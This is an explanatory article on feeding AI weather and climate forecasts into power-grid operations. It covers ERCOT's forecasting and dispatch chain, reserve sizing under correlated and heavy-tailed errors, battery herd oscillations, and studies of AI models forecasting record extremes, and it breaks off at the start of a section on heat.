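# Connecting AI weather and climate models to power plants and grids: how it can fail and how it can be made safe

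## How a weather forecast reaches a power plant

Grid operators use weather forecasts to estimate how much electricity people will use tomorrow and how much wind and solar plants will supply, and to decide which other plants must stand ready to cover the rest. For decades, these forecasts came from physics-based models, programs that solve equations of atmospheric motion. European and American weather centres now also issue forecasts from AI weather models, neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere.

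Connecting an AI weather or climate model to a power plant can mean anything from giving a planner a chart to letting a program change a generator's output without human supervision. There is no publicly known case of a single large weather or climate model directly controlling a national grid. But most of the steps between a forecast and a generator already exist, and many of them are automated.

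People sometimes use the term "climate super-model" for a model that might one day produce the forecasts at the start of that path. The term has no settled meaning, but it loosely covers any very large predictive model of the atmosphere or the Earth system that is trained at least partly on data and supplies many users at once. The word "climate" is slightly misleading, because the models that matter for tonight's electricity are weather models.

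### Why supply and demand must match

An alternating-current grid stores almost no energy of its own, so power plants must supply as much power at every moment as customers use and the lines lose. Batteries are part of the same balance, adding to demand when they charge and to supply when they discharge.

A grid's frequency shows whether electricity supply matches demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), an explanatory text from the body that writes North America's grid reliability standards, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine whose generators all turn in step. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand, raising the frequency above its scheduled value (60 hertz in North America), and slows down when supply falls short.

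Small mismatches occur all the time and correct themselves. Many electric motors draw less power as they slow, and most generators have a governor, a speed control that raises output when frequency drops. A typical governor has a "droop" of 5 percent, meaning it would use the generator's full output to counter a frequency error of 5 percent, or 3 hertz. A drop of 0.1 hertz therefore raises the output of a 500 megawatt (MW) unit by about 17 MW, a thirtieth of its full output. Large mismatches are more dangerous. According to NERC, without governors, the frequency after a loss of generation would keep falling until demand had shrunk to match the remaining supply, and it could fall far enough to cause cascading outages or the collapse of the whole system.

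### Where the weather comes in

Texas is a convenient example for the remaining steps because its grid is a separate interconnection with a single operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which publishes a good deal about its methods.

*Board Education*, a briefing for ERCOT's directors (Woodfin and Billo, 2024), called weather the "base driver" of demand over the hours and days that operators deal with. People turn on air conditioners in hot weather and heaters in cold weather. During the cold of February 2021, Texas demand reached 69 gigawatts (GW), above both the typical winter peak of 57 GW and the extreme-case figure of 67 GW (Kroposki, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*).

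Weather also sets the output of wind and solar plants. Khan (2025), in *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*, counted 39.8 GW of wind and 30.6 GW of solar capacity in Texas, with record outputs of 28.6 and 27.1 GW. Each of those records equals about a third of the highest demand the state had seen, 85.5 GW on 10 August 2023. Operators therefore watch net load:

net load = load − wind output − solar output

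Everything else on the system (gas, coal and nuclear plants, storage, imports) has to supply this remainder. An error in any of the three terms carries into the remainder, and more than one term can be wrong at once, since the same mass of cold air can raise heating demand and put ice on turbine blades. *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* (Mago) describes a February icing episode in which wind plant owners reported more and more turbines out of service as conditions worsened, and the forecasting companies used those reports to correct their icing forecasts.

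Weather also affects transmission lines, which can safely carry more power when cool wind removes their heat than on a hot, still afternoon. Operators have traditionally used fixed, cautious limits. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that weather-based line ratings would let them raise or lower those limits as conditions change. So a forecast can affect how much power a plant may send out as well as how much customers need.

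### The kinds of model

Every weather forecast begins with a starting state, an estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe at one moment. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations don't observe everywhere, so weather centres fill the gaps by blending the observations with a recent short forecast. This is called data assimilation. A physics-based model then uses the equations of motion to calculate, step by step, how the starting state changes. An AI weather model takes the same starting state, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input.

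The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs AI and physics-based models side by side. Its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), reached version 2 on 12 May 2026. ECMWF runs it four times a day, forecasting 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. When the first ensemble version entered service in July 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20 percent over leading physics-based models, at more than ten times the speed and with about a thousandth of the energy. However, the AI model used a coarser grid, with points 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble.

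The AI models still depend on physics-based ones. The AIFS ensemble needs physics-based data assimilation for its starting state. ECMWF also trained the first version on 38 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and on eight years of the centre's own operational analyses, which are also physics-based. The American weather agency NOAA has an AI model that emulates its physics-based Global Forecast System. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how NOAA made it by fine-tuning a model from Google DeepMind. NOAA now runs that model as a single forecast, as an AI ensemble and in a hybrid ensemble that mixes AI and physics. A power company that buys one physics-based and one AI forecast may therefore have two products that rely on much of the same data and physics-based modelling.

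A point forecast gives one value without indicating how likely other values are. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts that together represent the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF's has 51 members, which differ because ECMWF injects random noise into the model. The distinction matters especially for AI models because of how engineers train them. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes the single-forecast version as trained on mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. The prediction that minimises this error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a front is equally likely to reach a group of wind farms before or after six in the evening, and that output at six will be 1,000 MW if the front has arrived and zero if it has not. The best point forecast by mean squared error is 500 MW, a value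 that will not occur. A good ensemble has about half its members near 1,000 MW and half near zero, so an operator can prepare for both.

A weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere on given dates, hours to weeks ahead. A climate model predicts the statistics of weather over years and decades. It can estimate how often August afternoons in Dallas will pass 40 °C in the 2040s, but it can't forecast the weather on 10 August 2040. Weather models are therefore useful for daily operation, and climate models for planning decisions such as how many plants to build, how large to make the lines and how much winter protection to give the equipment.

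### From forecast to megawatts

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts hourly electricity demand for the week ahead and updates the forecast every hour. For the next two hours, it also forecasts demand in five-minute steps. ERCOT's own demand models are neural networks and linear regressions that use temperature, wind, cloud and sunshine at 49 weather stations, along with the day of the week and holidays. Machine learning has therefore been used for some time in the step after the weather model.

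ERCOT runs its in-house load model four times, using different weather forecasts. Two runs each apply a single forecast to the whole state. The third uses the most extreme available forecast for each zone for the day ahead, and the fourth does the same for day four and beyond. Woodfin and Billo reported that in 2024 the inputs came from four public weather models and three vendors, and that existing contracts would bring the total to fourteen forecasts. None of the four public models was an AI weather model. The fourteen forecasts would not all be independent, because vendors tie their products to particular numerical models.

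These varied forecasts have to be reduced to one number before a plant can act on them. Khan notes that ERCOT chooses which load forecast to use based on past performance and current weather. ERCOT publishes all the candidate forecasts and marks the one in use. For wind and solar, it buys forecasts from two vendors each, at stated probabilities. A "P80" wind forecast, for example, is the level that output should exceed 80% of the time.

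The published load forecast generally leaves out the cuts in demand that large customers make when power is scarce, because ERCOT wants those customers to see the scarcity and respond to it. Their response can help prevent the forecast shortage, which makes the forecast hard to judge afterwards.

The next step is unit commitment, the decision on which plants to start. It has to happen early because some generators are expensive to start or must run for a long time once they are on, as LibreTexts' *Economic Dispatch and Operations of Electric Utilities* explains. Nuclear and hydroelectric operators may commit weeks or months ahead. In Texas, plant owners make most of these decisions themselves, through the market, and ERCOT checks the result. According to its procedure manual (ERCOT, 2021), the day-ahead study normally ran from 14:30 to 16:00, and an hourly study then took over. If the studies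 show too little capacity, ERCOT can order more plants to start, though ESIG, an association of grid engineers, calls such orders rare. Elsewhere, the operator makes more of the decisions. ISO-NE's *Unit Commitment and Dispatch* (2024) describes software for New England that selects plants for each hour of the next day from the owners' offers.

By evening the plants are running, and dispatch software sets how much each should produce. Every five minutes it takes a fresh reading of the system and computes the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand without overloading a power line. Mago reports that a short-range solar forecast has fed directly into this calculation since 1 June 2021. If the forecast shows solar output falling as the sun goes down, the software raises the total output it assigns to other plants before the meters register the drop. At this step, a weather-driven prediction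 changes generators' output with no forecaster or engineer in between.

Five minutes is too long to leave frequency alone, so a faster program corrects the dispatch. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), a training course, pairs the two as the main real-time processes. According to ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service*, the faster program signals generators every four seconds, as needed, to raise or lower output. The Texas version needs only the frequency. A grid with neighbours must also honour its agreed imports and exports, and its software computes an "area control error". Leaving aside small corrections, NERC gives it as

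ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, is the area's share of the duty to support frequency. With B at −50, suppose an area has bought 300 MW, is taking in 310, and measures 60.01 hertz. Its error is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW, so it should generate 5 MW more. The formula contains no forecast of any kind.

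The last defences also act automatically. Governors respond within seconds to the frequency at their own terminals. If the frequency still falls to a preset value, under-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers, some within a fraction of a second. Engineers choose the thresholds and the blocks in advance.

| Step | Timescale | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and starting state | Every six hours at ECMWF | The weather centre's data assimilation software |
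| Weather model | Hours to about 15 days ahead | A physics-based or AI model |
| Load, wind and solar forecasts | Two hours to seven days ahead in Texas | Operator's and vendors' models; ERCOT picks the load forecast to use |
| Unit commitment | Usually the day before, with hourly updates | Plant owners or the operator's software, depending on the market |
| Dispatch | Every five minutes | Software, with an operator able to step in |
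| Automatic frequency control | Every few seconds | Software |
| Governors | Within seconds | A device at each generator |
| Under-frequency relays | Fractions of a second to seconds | Preset devices |

The fast steps do not take the weather into account, but they can only use the capacity that the slow steps have left available. A governor cannot raise the output of a plant that is already at full output or has not been started. According to NERC, the amount of running but unused capacity directly influences how well a grid can arrest a fall in frequency. A forecast error made the day before can reduce that capacity, although the forecast also influences how much reserve operators hold against error.

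### Four levels of connection

The danger of a bad forecast depends heavily on what stands between the model and the equipment. There are four levels of connection, and each leaves people less time to catch a mistake than the one before.

**Level 1, input to long-term planning.** ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts demand ten years ahead. The method in its *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) combines weather with economic and calendar data, and ERCOT has built its scenarios of summer peak demand by running the forecast model with weather from past years. A climate model would fit naturally here, since it could supply projected weather for the 2030s instead. An error at this level might leave a region with too few power plants, but the shortage would take years to develop, and planners can revise the forecast in the meantime.

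**Level 2, advice to an operator.** A person reads the model's output and decides what to do. On weekdays, ERCOT publishes a rating of how far load, wind and solar may differ from forecast two days later. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) for 23 July rated the potential error in net load as medium, which by its thresholds means that demand on the other plants could exceed the forecast by 2,000 to 4,000 MW. The report does not adjust any generators, but advice can come very close to doing so. Kroposki shows a prototype AI assistant that diagnoses a problem and proposes new generator settings for the operator to approve or reject. Grid operators seem to prefer software in this advisory role. In an International Energy Agency survey cited by CSIS, 23 percent of them reported using AI in daily operations, while many were sceptical of relying on it for critical decisions.

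**At level 3, the software acts by default unless a person vetoes it.** The Texas dispatch software works roughly this way. It sends instructions every five minutes, and an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed to them. The procedure manual of ERCOT (2025) directs staff to run the software by hand or enter an offset, as needed, when frequency strays by 0.1 hertz or more or when over 450 MW of generation is suddenly lost. An earlier edition, ERCOT (2024), has separate procedures for weather forecast errors and for failure of the dispatch software. The software uses the solar forecast, so a weather forecast already affects dispatch in Texas unless an operator intervenes. The veto's usefulness depends on the operators' workload. Nobody can check every plant's instruction every five minutes, and operators are more likely to notice a wrong total than a wrong assumption behind it.

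**Level 4, closed loop.** The model's output changes equipment settings and no person reviews the individual changes. Automatic frequency control is the established example, since four seconds is too short for a person to veto a change. The program measures the frequency again within seconds, so it can soon correct its errors. A weather model would reach this level if, say, its wind forecast alone set the charging of a large battery. Errors in that loop would be harder to correct, because a wrong forecast for 6 p.m. may not be noticed until then, when the battery is already empty. Utilities use some closed-loop AI for narrower tasks, but *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous AI control of the grid.

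## How a forecast error becomes a power shortage: the theory

A forecast error does not disconnect anyone by itself. Plants that are already running can raise their output, batteries can discharge, and neighbouring grids may have power to sell. Customers lose supply when the error exceeds all the spare capacity that can respond in time. *Duration-Aware Ramp Adequacy Screening* (2026), a paper on how quickly plants can change their output, defines the loss as the demand that goes unserved:

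unserved energy = sum over all intervals of max(0, net load − generation) × length of the interval

How fast plants can raise their output matters as well as their capacity. Suppose operators expect net load to rise by 2,000 MW over an hour, and the available plants can together add 40 MW a minute. They can follow that rise. But if the same rise takes only half an hour, the plants will have added just 1,200 MW by then, leaving 800 MW of demand without supply. They need another 20 minutes to catch up, and about 330 MWh goes unserved in total, even though the forecast size of the rise was correct.

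### How much reserve to hold

Operators hold reserve against such errors, and reserve costs money whether or not anyone uses it. Let r be the price of keeping one megawatt ready for an hour, and v the cost to society of one megawatt-hour that customers want and do not get. With R megawatts of reserve, the expected cost of an hour is

cost = r × R + v × (expected size of any error beyond R)

One more megawatt of reserve adds r to the bill for certain. It saves v, but only if the error turns out larger than R. Buying more therefore pays as long as v times the chance of shortage is greater than r, and the cheapest amount is the one at which

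chance of shortage = r / v

This is the solution to the "newsvendor" problem in economics, in which a newsagent must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many will sell. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states it as a quantile: the cheapest reserve is the level that the error stays below in a fraction 1 − r/v of cases.

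Suppose reserve costs $30 per megawatt for each hour and unserved energy costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Total cost is then lowest when the chance of a shortage in any hour is 0.3 percent, which amounts to about 26 hours a year. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the operator reaches this level by holding reserve equal to 2.75 standard deviations of the forecast error.

Regulators often set a reliability target instead of a price for unserved energy. *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema* (Yu and Tang, 2025) gives two common measures: the probability that demand exceeds available capacity, which a North American standard uses, and the expected amount of unserved energy, which Australia uses. A target still implies a price. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) gives the example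 of a target that allows reserve to fall short in 4 hours a year, or about 0.05 percent of the time. If reserve costs $30 per megawatt-hour, choosing that target implies valuing unserved energy at about $60,000 per megawatt-hour.

The rule treats the thousandth megawatt of shortage as no more costly than the first, so it sets too little reserve if a deep shortage can bring down a whole grid. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) therefore adds a second measure, the average size of the error in cases beyond the chosen quantile.

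### Why a forecast of the average cannot set the reserve

The rule needs a quantile far out in the tail of the errors, but a point forecast gives only the centre. In the earlier example, a front may leave wind farms producing either 1,000 MW or nothing, so an operator who schedules the average of 500 MW needs 500 MW of reserve to be safe. On an evening of steady wind, when output will be between 480 and 520 MW, the point forecast is also 500 MW, but 20 MW of reserve is enough.

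A common remedy is to add a fixed margin based on past errors. The 2021 net-load paper notes that this assumes the uncertainty is the same at all times. Such a margin is too large on most days and too small on some days when the reserve is needed. The paper's method instead sets the reserve for each half-hour as the gap between the median forecast and a chosen quantile. A version that lets the extremes vary with conditions required less reserve than a simpler version in 56 to 81 percent of half-hours, depending on the risk level, and more in the rest.

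An ensemble forecast helps, but it has too few members to show the rarest outcomes. Even if an ensemble is perfect and has 51 equally likely members, the same number as ECMWF's, the outcome will be above the highest member about once in 52 times, or 2 percent of the time. The 0.3 percent level is higher still, so someone has to estimate it by fitting a curve to the ensemble and extending it.

The stated probabilities can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues forecast the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors a day ahead. One of their models gave ranges that should have contained the actual use 90 percent of the time but did so only 63.4 percent of the time. Cluster use had risen in mid-May, and about 61 percent of the training period came before then, so the model had apparently learned its error ranges mostly from quieter conditions. Shifting the ranges according to recent errors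 raised coverage to 87.3 percent. A computer cluster is much smaller and more erratic than a national grid, but any model trained mostly on milder conditions than those it forecasts could fail in the same way.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to consequences because it matters when an error occurs. In *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty*, Meng, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that two forecasts with errors of similar size can lead to quite different battery schedules. An error in the afternoon may leave a battery empty at seven in the evening, when the grid needs it, while an equal error at another hour changes almost nothing. Using German wind and solar data, they trained a forecasting model to lower the cost of the resulting battery schedule rather than to reduce forecast error. In simulation, this cut the extra cost of not having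 a perfect forecast by about 24 percent.

### When errors arrive together

Net load has several sources of error, and the reserve must cover their sum. If the standard deviations of the load and wind errors are σL and σW, the standard deviation of the total is

σ = √(σL² + σW² + 2ρ σL σW)

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, positive when they tend to push towards shortage at the same time. Take 0.6 GW for load and 1.6 GW for wind, again as an illustration, with normal errors and the 0.3 percent target.

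| Correlation ρ | Combined standard deviation | Reserve needed | Chance of shortage with 4.7 GW held |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (errors tend to cancel) | 1.40 GW | 3.85 GW | 0.04% |
| 0 (independent) | 1.71 GW | 4.7 GW | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.97 GW | 5.4 GW | 0.9% |
| 1 (errors always coincide) | 2.2 GW | 6.05 GW | 1.6% |

If an operator assumes independence and the worst case holds instead, the risk of shortage is more than five times what the operator intended. The shortages are also deeper, so expected unserved energy rises about eightfold, from 1.5 to 13 MWh per hour. At the prices above, holding 4.7 GW of reserve instead of 6.05 GW saves around $40,000 an hour in reserve costs but adds around $110,000 an hour in expected costs from unserved energy.

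An error in the weather forecast can easily produce such a correlation. Suppose the load error and the wind error each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same mistake about a cold front, and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. *Compound Climate Risk-Aware Electricity Dispatch* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a shared cause of this kind in its model of storm damage. It treats the repair times of local power lines as independent within a given weather scenario, but all the lines share that scenario, so their outages are correlated. The paper also cites a 2025 thunderstorm over Western Australia, when a single cloud system cut the output of solar panels on thousands of separate roofs and the demand left for the grid rose by 49 percent in 40 minutes.

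Sizing reserve for each source separately and adding the results would be safe but expensive. With normally distributed errors, this gives 1.65 + 4.4 = 6.05 GW, the same as assuming that the errors always coincide. *Wind Energy* (2013) recommends first combining the distributions of load errors, wind errors and plant failures, then sizing the reserve from the combined distribution. This can save a good deal of money, but only if the correlations in that distribution are right.

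Correlation between sources whose errors add up raises the reserve needed, but correlation between hours can lower it, and ignoring that correlation can leave reserve too high. Yao and colleagues sized a reserve to cover the largest error in a 24-hour period. Errors in neighbouring hours had a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers simulated each hour independently, the 24 separate draws produced too many extremes, and the method set the reserve at 9.43 kW, although 7.59 kW would have cost less overall.

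The same arithmetic applies to buying several forecasts. The average of n equally good forecasts has a standard error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

where c is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Fourteen independent forecasts, the number ERCOT had contracts for, would cut the error to 27 percent of a single forecast's. If c is 0.5, the average still has 73 percent of the error. AI models that share training data and starting states could have a high c, though only measurement on real weather can establish how high. If a single climate super-model replaced all fourteen, c would be 1 and the average would be no better than one forecast.

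### When many controllers answer the same signal

The errors described so far come from outside the grid, and nothing that operators or batteries do changes them. But when many automatic controllers respond to a signal that their own actions affect, those actions change the errors too.

If twelve batteries each run software that offsets a tenth of any imbalance on the grid, together they offset 120% of it. Suppose a brief surplus of 100 MW appears, but the batteries respond after it has passed. Their combined charging of 120 MW then causes a shortage. They respond late to that too, causing a surplus of 144 MW, then a shortage of 173 MW. With five batteries, the sequence would be 100, −50, 25, −12.5 MW, and the disturbance would die out. In general, each imbalance is −k times the previous one, where k is the batteries' combined response as a fraction of the imbalance. Disturbances shrink if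 k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, until the batteries reach their limits. Each battery alone has a k of 0.1, so a test of one battery would not reveal the problem.

A weather forecast alone cannot sustain this loop, because charging a battery does not change the wind. If a thousand batteries follow the same wrong wind forecast, they produce one large error in one direction, as in the bottom row of the table. Oscillation requires a signal that the batteries' own actions can change, such as a price, a measured imbalance or a forecast of net load that takes recent demand as an input. An AI system that combines a weather model with market data could produce both the one-directional error and the oscillation.

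*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011), which predates the current AI models, gives a formal model of a market in which the operator sets the next price from the last observed demand and customers then respond to it. Near the balance point, k is the elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply, where elasticity is the percentage change for a 1 percent change in price. The paper proves that the market is stable if k stays below 1 and warns that it may become unstable above that. Storage and flexible demand raise k by making customers more responsive. The model leaves out network limits and assumes ample reserve, so it describes a mechanism but cannot predict when a particular grid would become unstable.

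Something close to this has happened in the Netherlands. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, publishes imbalance prices in real time and pays companies whose deviations from schedule help the grid, a practice it calls passive balancing (TenneT, *Electricity market*). In November 2024 TenneT reported that companies were reacting so strongly and quickly to the published data that the reserve it was calling on kept swinging by up to 1 GW. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) reports that TenneT regarded the swings as a risk to the stability of the whole continental grid. TenneT lengthened the delay before publication from two minutes to five, held more reserve, redesigned its own controller and limited the speed at which equipment could respond to 20 percent of capacity per minute. Dutch grid companies then asked the regulator to add a speed limit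 to the national grid code. Their request, *Codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (Netbeheer Nederland, 2025), warns that the effect will grow as companies install more batteries and flexible demand.

The longer delay is a debatable remedy, since late responses drive the simple loop above. Lips and Lens were not certain that the measures would work. They modelled the loss of a 200 MW plant and two companies that could each respond with 150 MW. A response from one company helps, but if both respond they overshoot by 100 MW. Each company profits if it acts alone and loses if both act. In one equilibrium of this game, each company acts at random, with a probability that depends on the possible gain and loss. In the least favourable case that probability was 0.71, so both acted, and overshot, about half the time. In other equilibria only one company responds, but the two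 would need some way to agree on which.

Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated batteries on the Belgian grid with 2023 market data to find the point at which adding more starts to do harm. Each battery charged or discharged at full power once the published price crossed a threshold. With 200 MW of such batteries, the cost of balancing the grid fell by about 12.5 percent. With 450 MW or more, the cost was higher than with no such batteries. The owners still made money at that point, so they had no financial reason to stop. An operator who monitored only averages over 15 minutes, the period used for payments, would have missed most of the oscillation, because the minute-by-minute swings cancelled out.

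Other simulations show the same mechanism. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) found that households with storage and real-time prices gradually synchronized, producing extreme peaks in demand. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) found the same with heating and cooling equipment, and named sharp price changes and a lack of variety among users' bids as causes. *Implementing Flexible Demand* (2017) gives the example of dishwashers that all look for the cheapest hour and would probably all start in the same second. Diversity among the controllers should therefore help prevent synchronization.

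Shared signals can still be useful in small amounts. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) concludes from experience in several countries that passive balancing can benefit both the companies and the grid operator, provided that prices are clear and stable. The Belgian results also show a benefit up to a few hundred megawatts. But the safe amount depends on what everyone else has connected, which the owner of a single battery cannot see.

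### How little time there is

Frequency sets the shortest deadline. The heavy rotating parts of generators store energy, and engineers describe the amount by an inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the machines' full rated power. A 40 GW system with an H of 4 seconds stores 160 gigawatt-seconds, or about 44 MWh. When a large plant fails, the other machines make up the missing power from this store and slow down. The energy varies with the square of the speed, which leads to a standard formula for the first moments:

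initial fall in frequency per second = (lost power × normal frequency) / (2 × H × system size)

If the system runs at 50 hertz and loses 1.5 GW, its frequency falls at 1.5 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 40), or about 0.23 hertz per second. If nothing responded and the rate stayed constant, the frequency would reach 49 hertz in a little over four seconds.

A weather forecast error rarely removes 1.5 GW in an instant, but it can affect frequency less directly. A forecast of strong wind may lead operators or plant owners to leave off conventional generators that would have supplied both inertia and reserve. If H is 2 seconds, frequency falls at 0.47 hertz per second after the same loss, and the time available is halved. *Investigation of persistent sub-synchronous oscillations in the Netherlands* (Boricic, 2025) reports a very large drop in the inertia of the Dutch system between 2020 and 2024, as wind and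 solar plants pushed conventional generators out of the market.

These times determine where human approval is possible. A person can reasonably approve decisions about which plants to start, how much reserve to buy and how to schedule a battery for the next day, because each allows about an hour or more. Five-minute dispatch leaves a person only enough time to veto a decision. Governors, under-frequency relays, fast battery response and four-second frequency control act too quickly even for a veto, so people can only set their rules and limits beforehand.

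Feedback can push a slower action into the same category. At k = 1.2, a disturbance doubles in about four rounds. That takes 20 minutes if the controllers act every five minutes, which gives an operator a chance to intervene, but only 16 seconds if they act every four seconds.

### The distributions that no formula provides

All the reserve figures above depend on errors following a normal distribution. The combined error could instead have the same standard deviation of 1.71 GW but more frequent extremes, as in a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The 4.7 GW of reserve would then leave a 0.9 percent chance of shortage instead of 0.3 percent, and the operator would need 6.9 GW to reach the target. This increase is larger than the one from switching from independent to perfectly correlated errors, and a year of ordinary days might not be enough to show which distribution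 is correct.

The rule depends on rare hours for which there are few data. A 0.3 percent chance is about 26 hours a year, and those hours probably come in clusters, from a few storms and cold spells. Yu and Tang found that ordinary quantile forecasts cannot learn the distribution of such rare events, because common observations dominate the training. They instead fitted a distribution designed for extremes to peak demand alone, and let it vary with the weather and the calendar. In their case study, this method met the same risk requirement with 38 percent less committed capacity over a year than the usual industry method. But it still learns from the conditions of past peaks, so it must extrapolate to weather outside that record, and nobody can check the extrapolation in advance.

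The error distribution also depends on the forecasting method, as *Duration-Aware Ramp Adequacy Screening* notes, and on how far ahead the forecast looks and what information it uses. An operator who switches to a new weather model therefore can't simply keep the old error statistics. Developers can test a new model on past weather, which helps, but it starts with no record in live use. The second version of ECMWF's AI model, for example, entered service in May 2026 and has not yet been through a northern winter.

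## AI weather models tested on record heat, cold and wind

The amount of reserve a grid needs depends on rare hours, which often have extreme heat, cold or wind. A physics-based model applies the same equations on a record-breaking day as on any other. An AI weather model relies on patterns in past weather, and it has no past example of a record-breaking value for that place and time of year. Its accuracy on ordinary days does not show that it can extrapolate, which means forecasting conditions beyond the range of its training data.

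### The records of 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest peer-reviewed test of AI weather models on record heat, cold and wind. For each calendar month in each of 244,450 grid cells on land, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017. In the 2020 data, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records that went beyond those limits. They counted each grid cell separately, twice a day, so one heatwave contributes many records.

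The researchers tested three AI models that produce point forecasts, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. They compared these with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. They measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. The gap was widest in the first few days, when operators and plant owners decide which plants to start.

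The AI forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast roughly the right number.

The result held in 2018, in different seasons and in most climate zones. It also held for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather run on ECMWF's operational data, although that version of GraphCast had trained on data from the test year. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the findings a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who studies AI forecasts at Uppsala University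 and was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three models belong to an older generation. Newer AI models produce ensemble forecasts.

### Why a point forecast rarely shows a record

As in the earlier wind-farm example, a model trained on squared error gives a point forecast equal to the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The best point forecast is 38 °C, which doesn't show that the chance of breaking the record is about 7 percent.

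On days when the record is broken, the average temperature is 41.9 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.9 °C too low, even though it is the best possible forecast of the mean. The average shortfall is 4.7 °C on days that beat the record by at least 1 °C, and 5.6 °C on days that beat it by at least 2 °C. The error therefore grows steadily with the margin even though there is no failure to extrapolate. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that choosing cases because their outcomes were extreme makes even an ideal forecast of the mean look too mild.

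This accounts for much of the pattern in the AI errors, but it cannot by itself explain why HRES did better. If a physics-based model's single run were a random draw from the same distribution, it would also be 3.9 °C too low on average on record days, because the draw would be independent of the actual outcome. Its RMSE would be 4.4 °C, compared with 4.0 °C for the mean forecast. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as better information about the coming extreme or a more favourable standard of comparison.

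For temperature, the results seem to depend heavily on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test on a coarser grid, checking all the models against one dataset and then all of them against the other. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts two days ahead, and both rows in each pair cover the same ERA5 records.

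| Records and data used to measure the error | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat, operational analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold, ERA5 (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold, operational analysis (°C) | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind, operational analysis (m/s) | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

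For heat and cold, each kind of model did better when tested against the data it was closest to. The ranking for wind was the same whichever data were used, which makes the wind result of Zhang and colleagues harder to dismiss. But that result depends partly on how the cases are chosen. When HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

### Heat

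An ensemble allows a fairer test because it can show a small chance of a record even when its average is well below that record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) compared two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covered land in 2022, with forecasts made between 12 hours and five days ahead.

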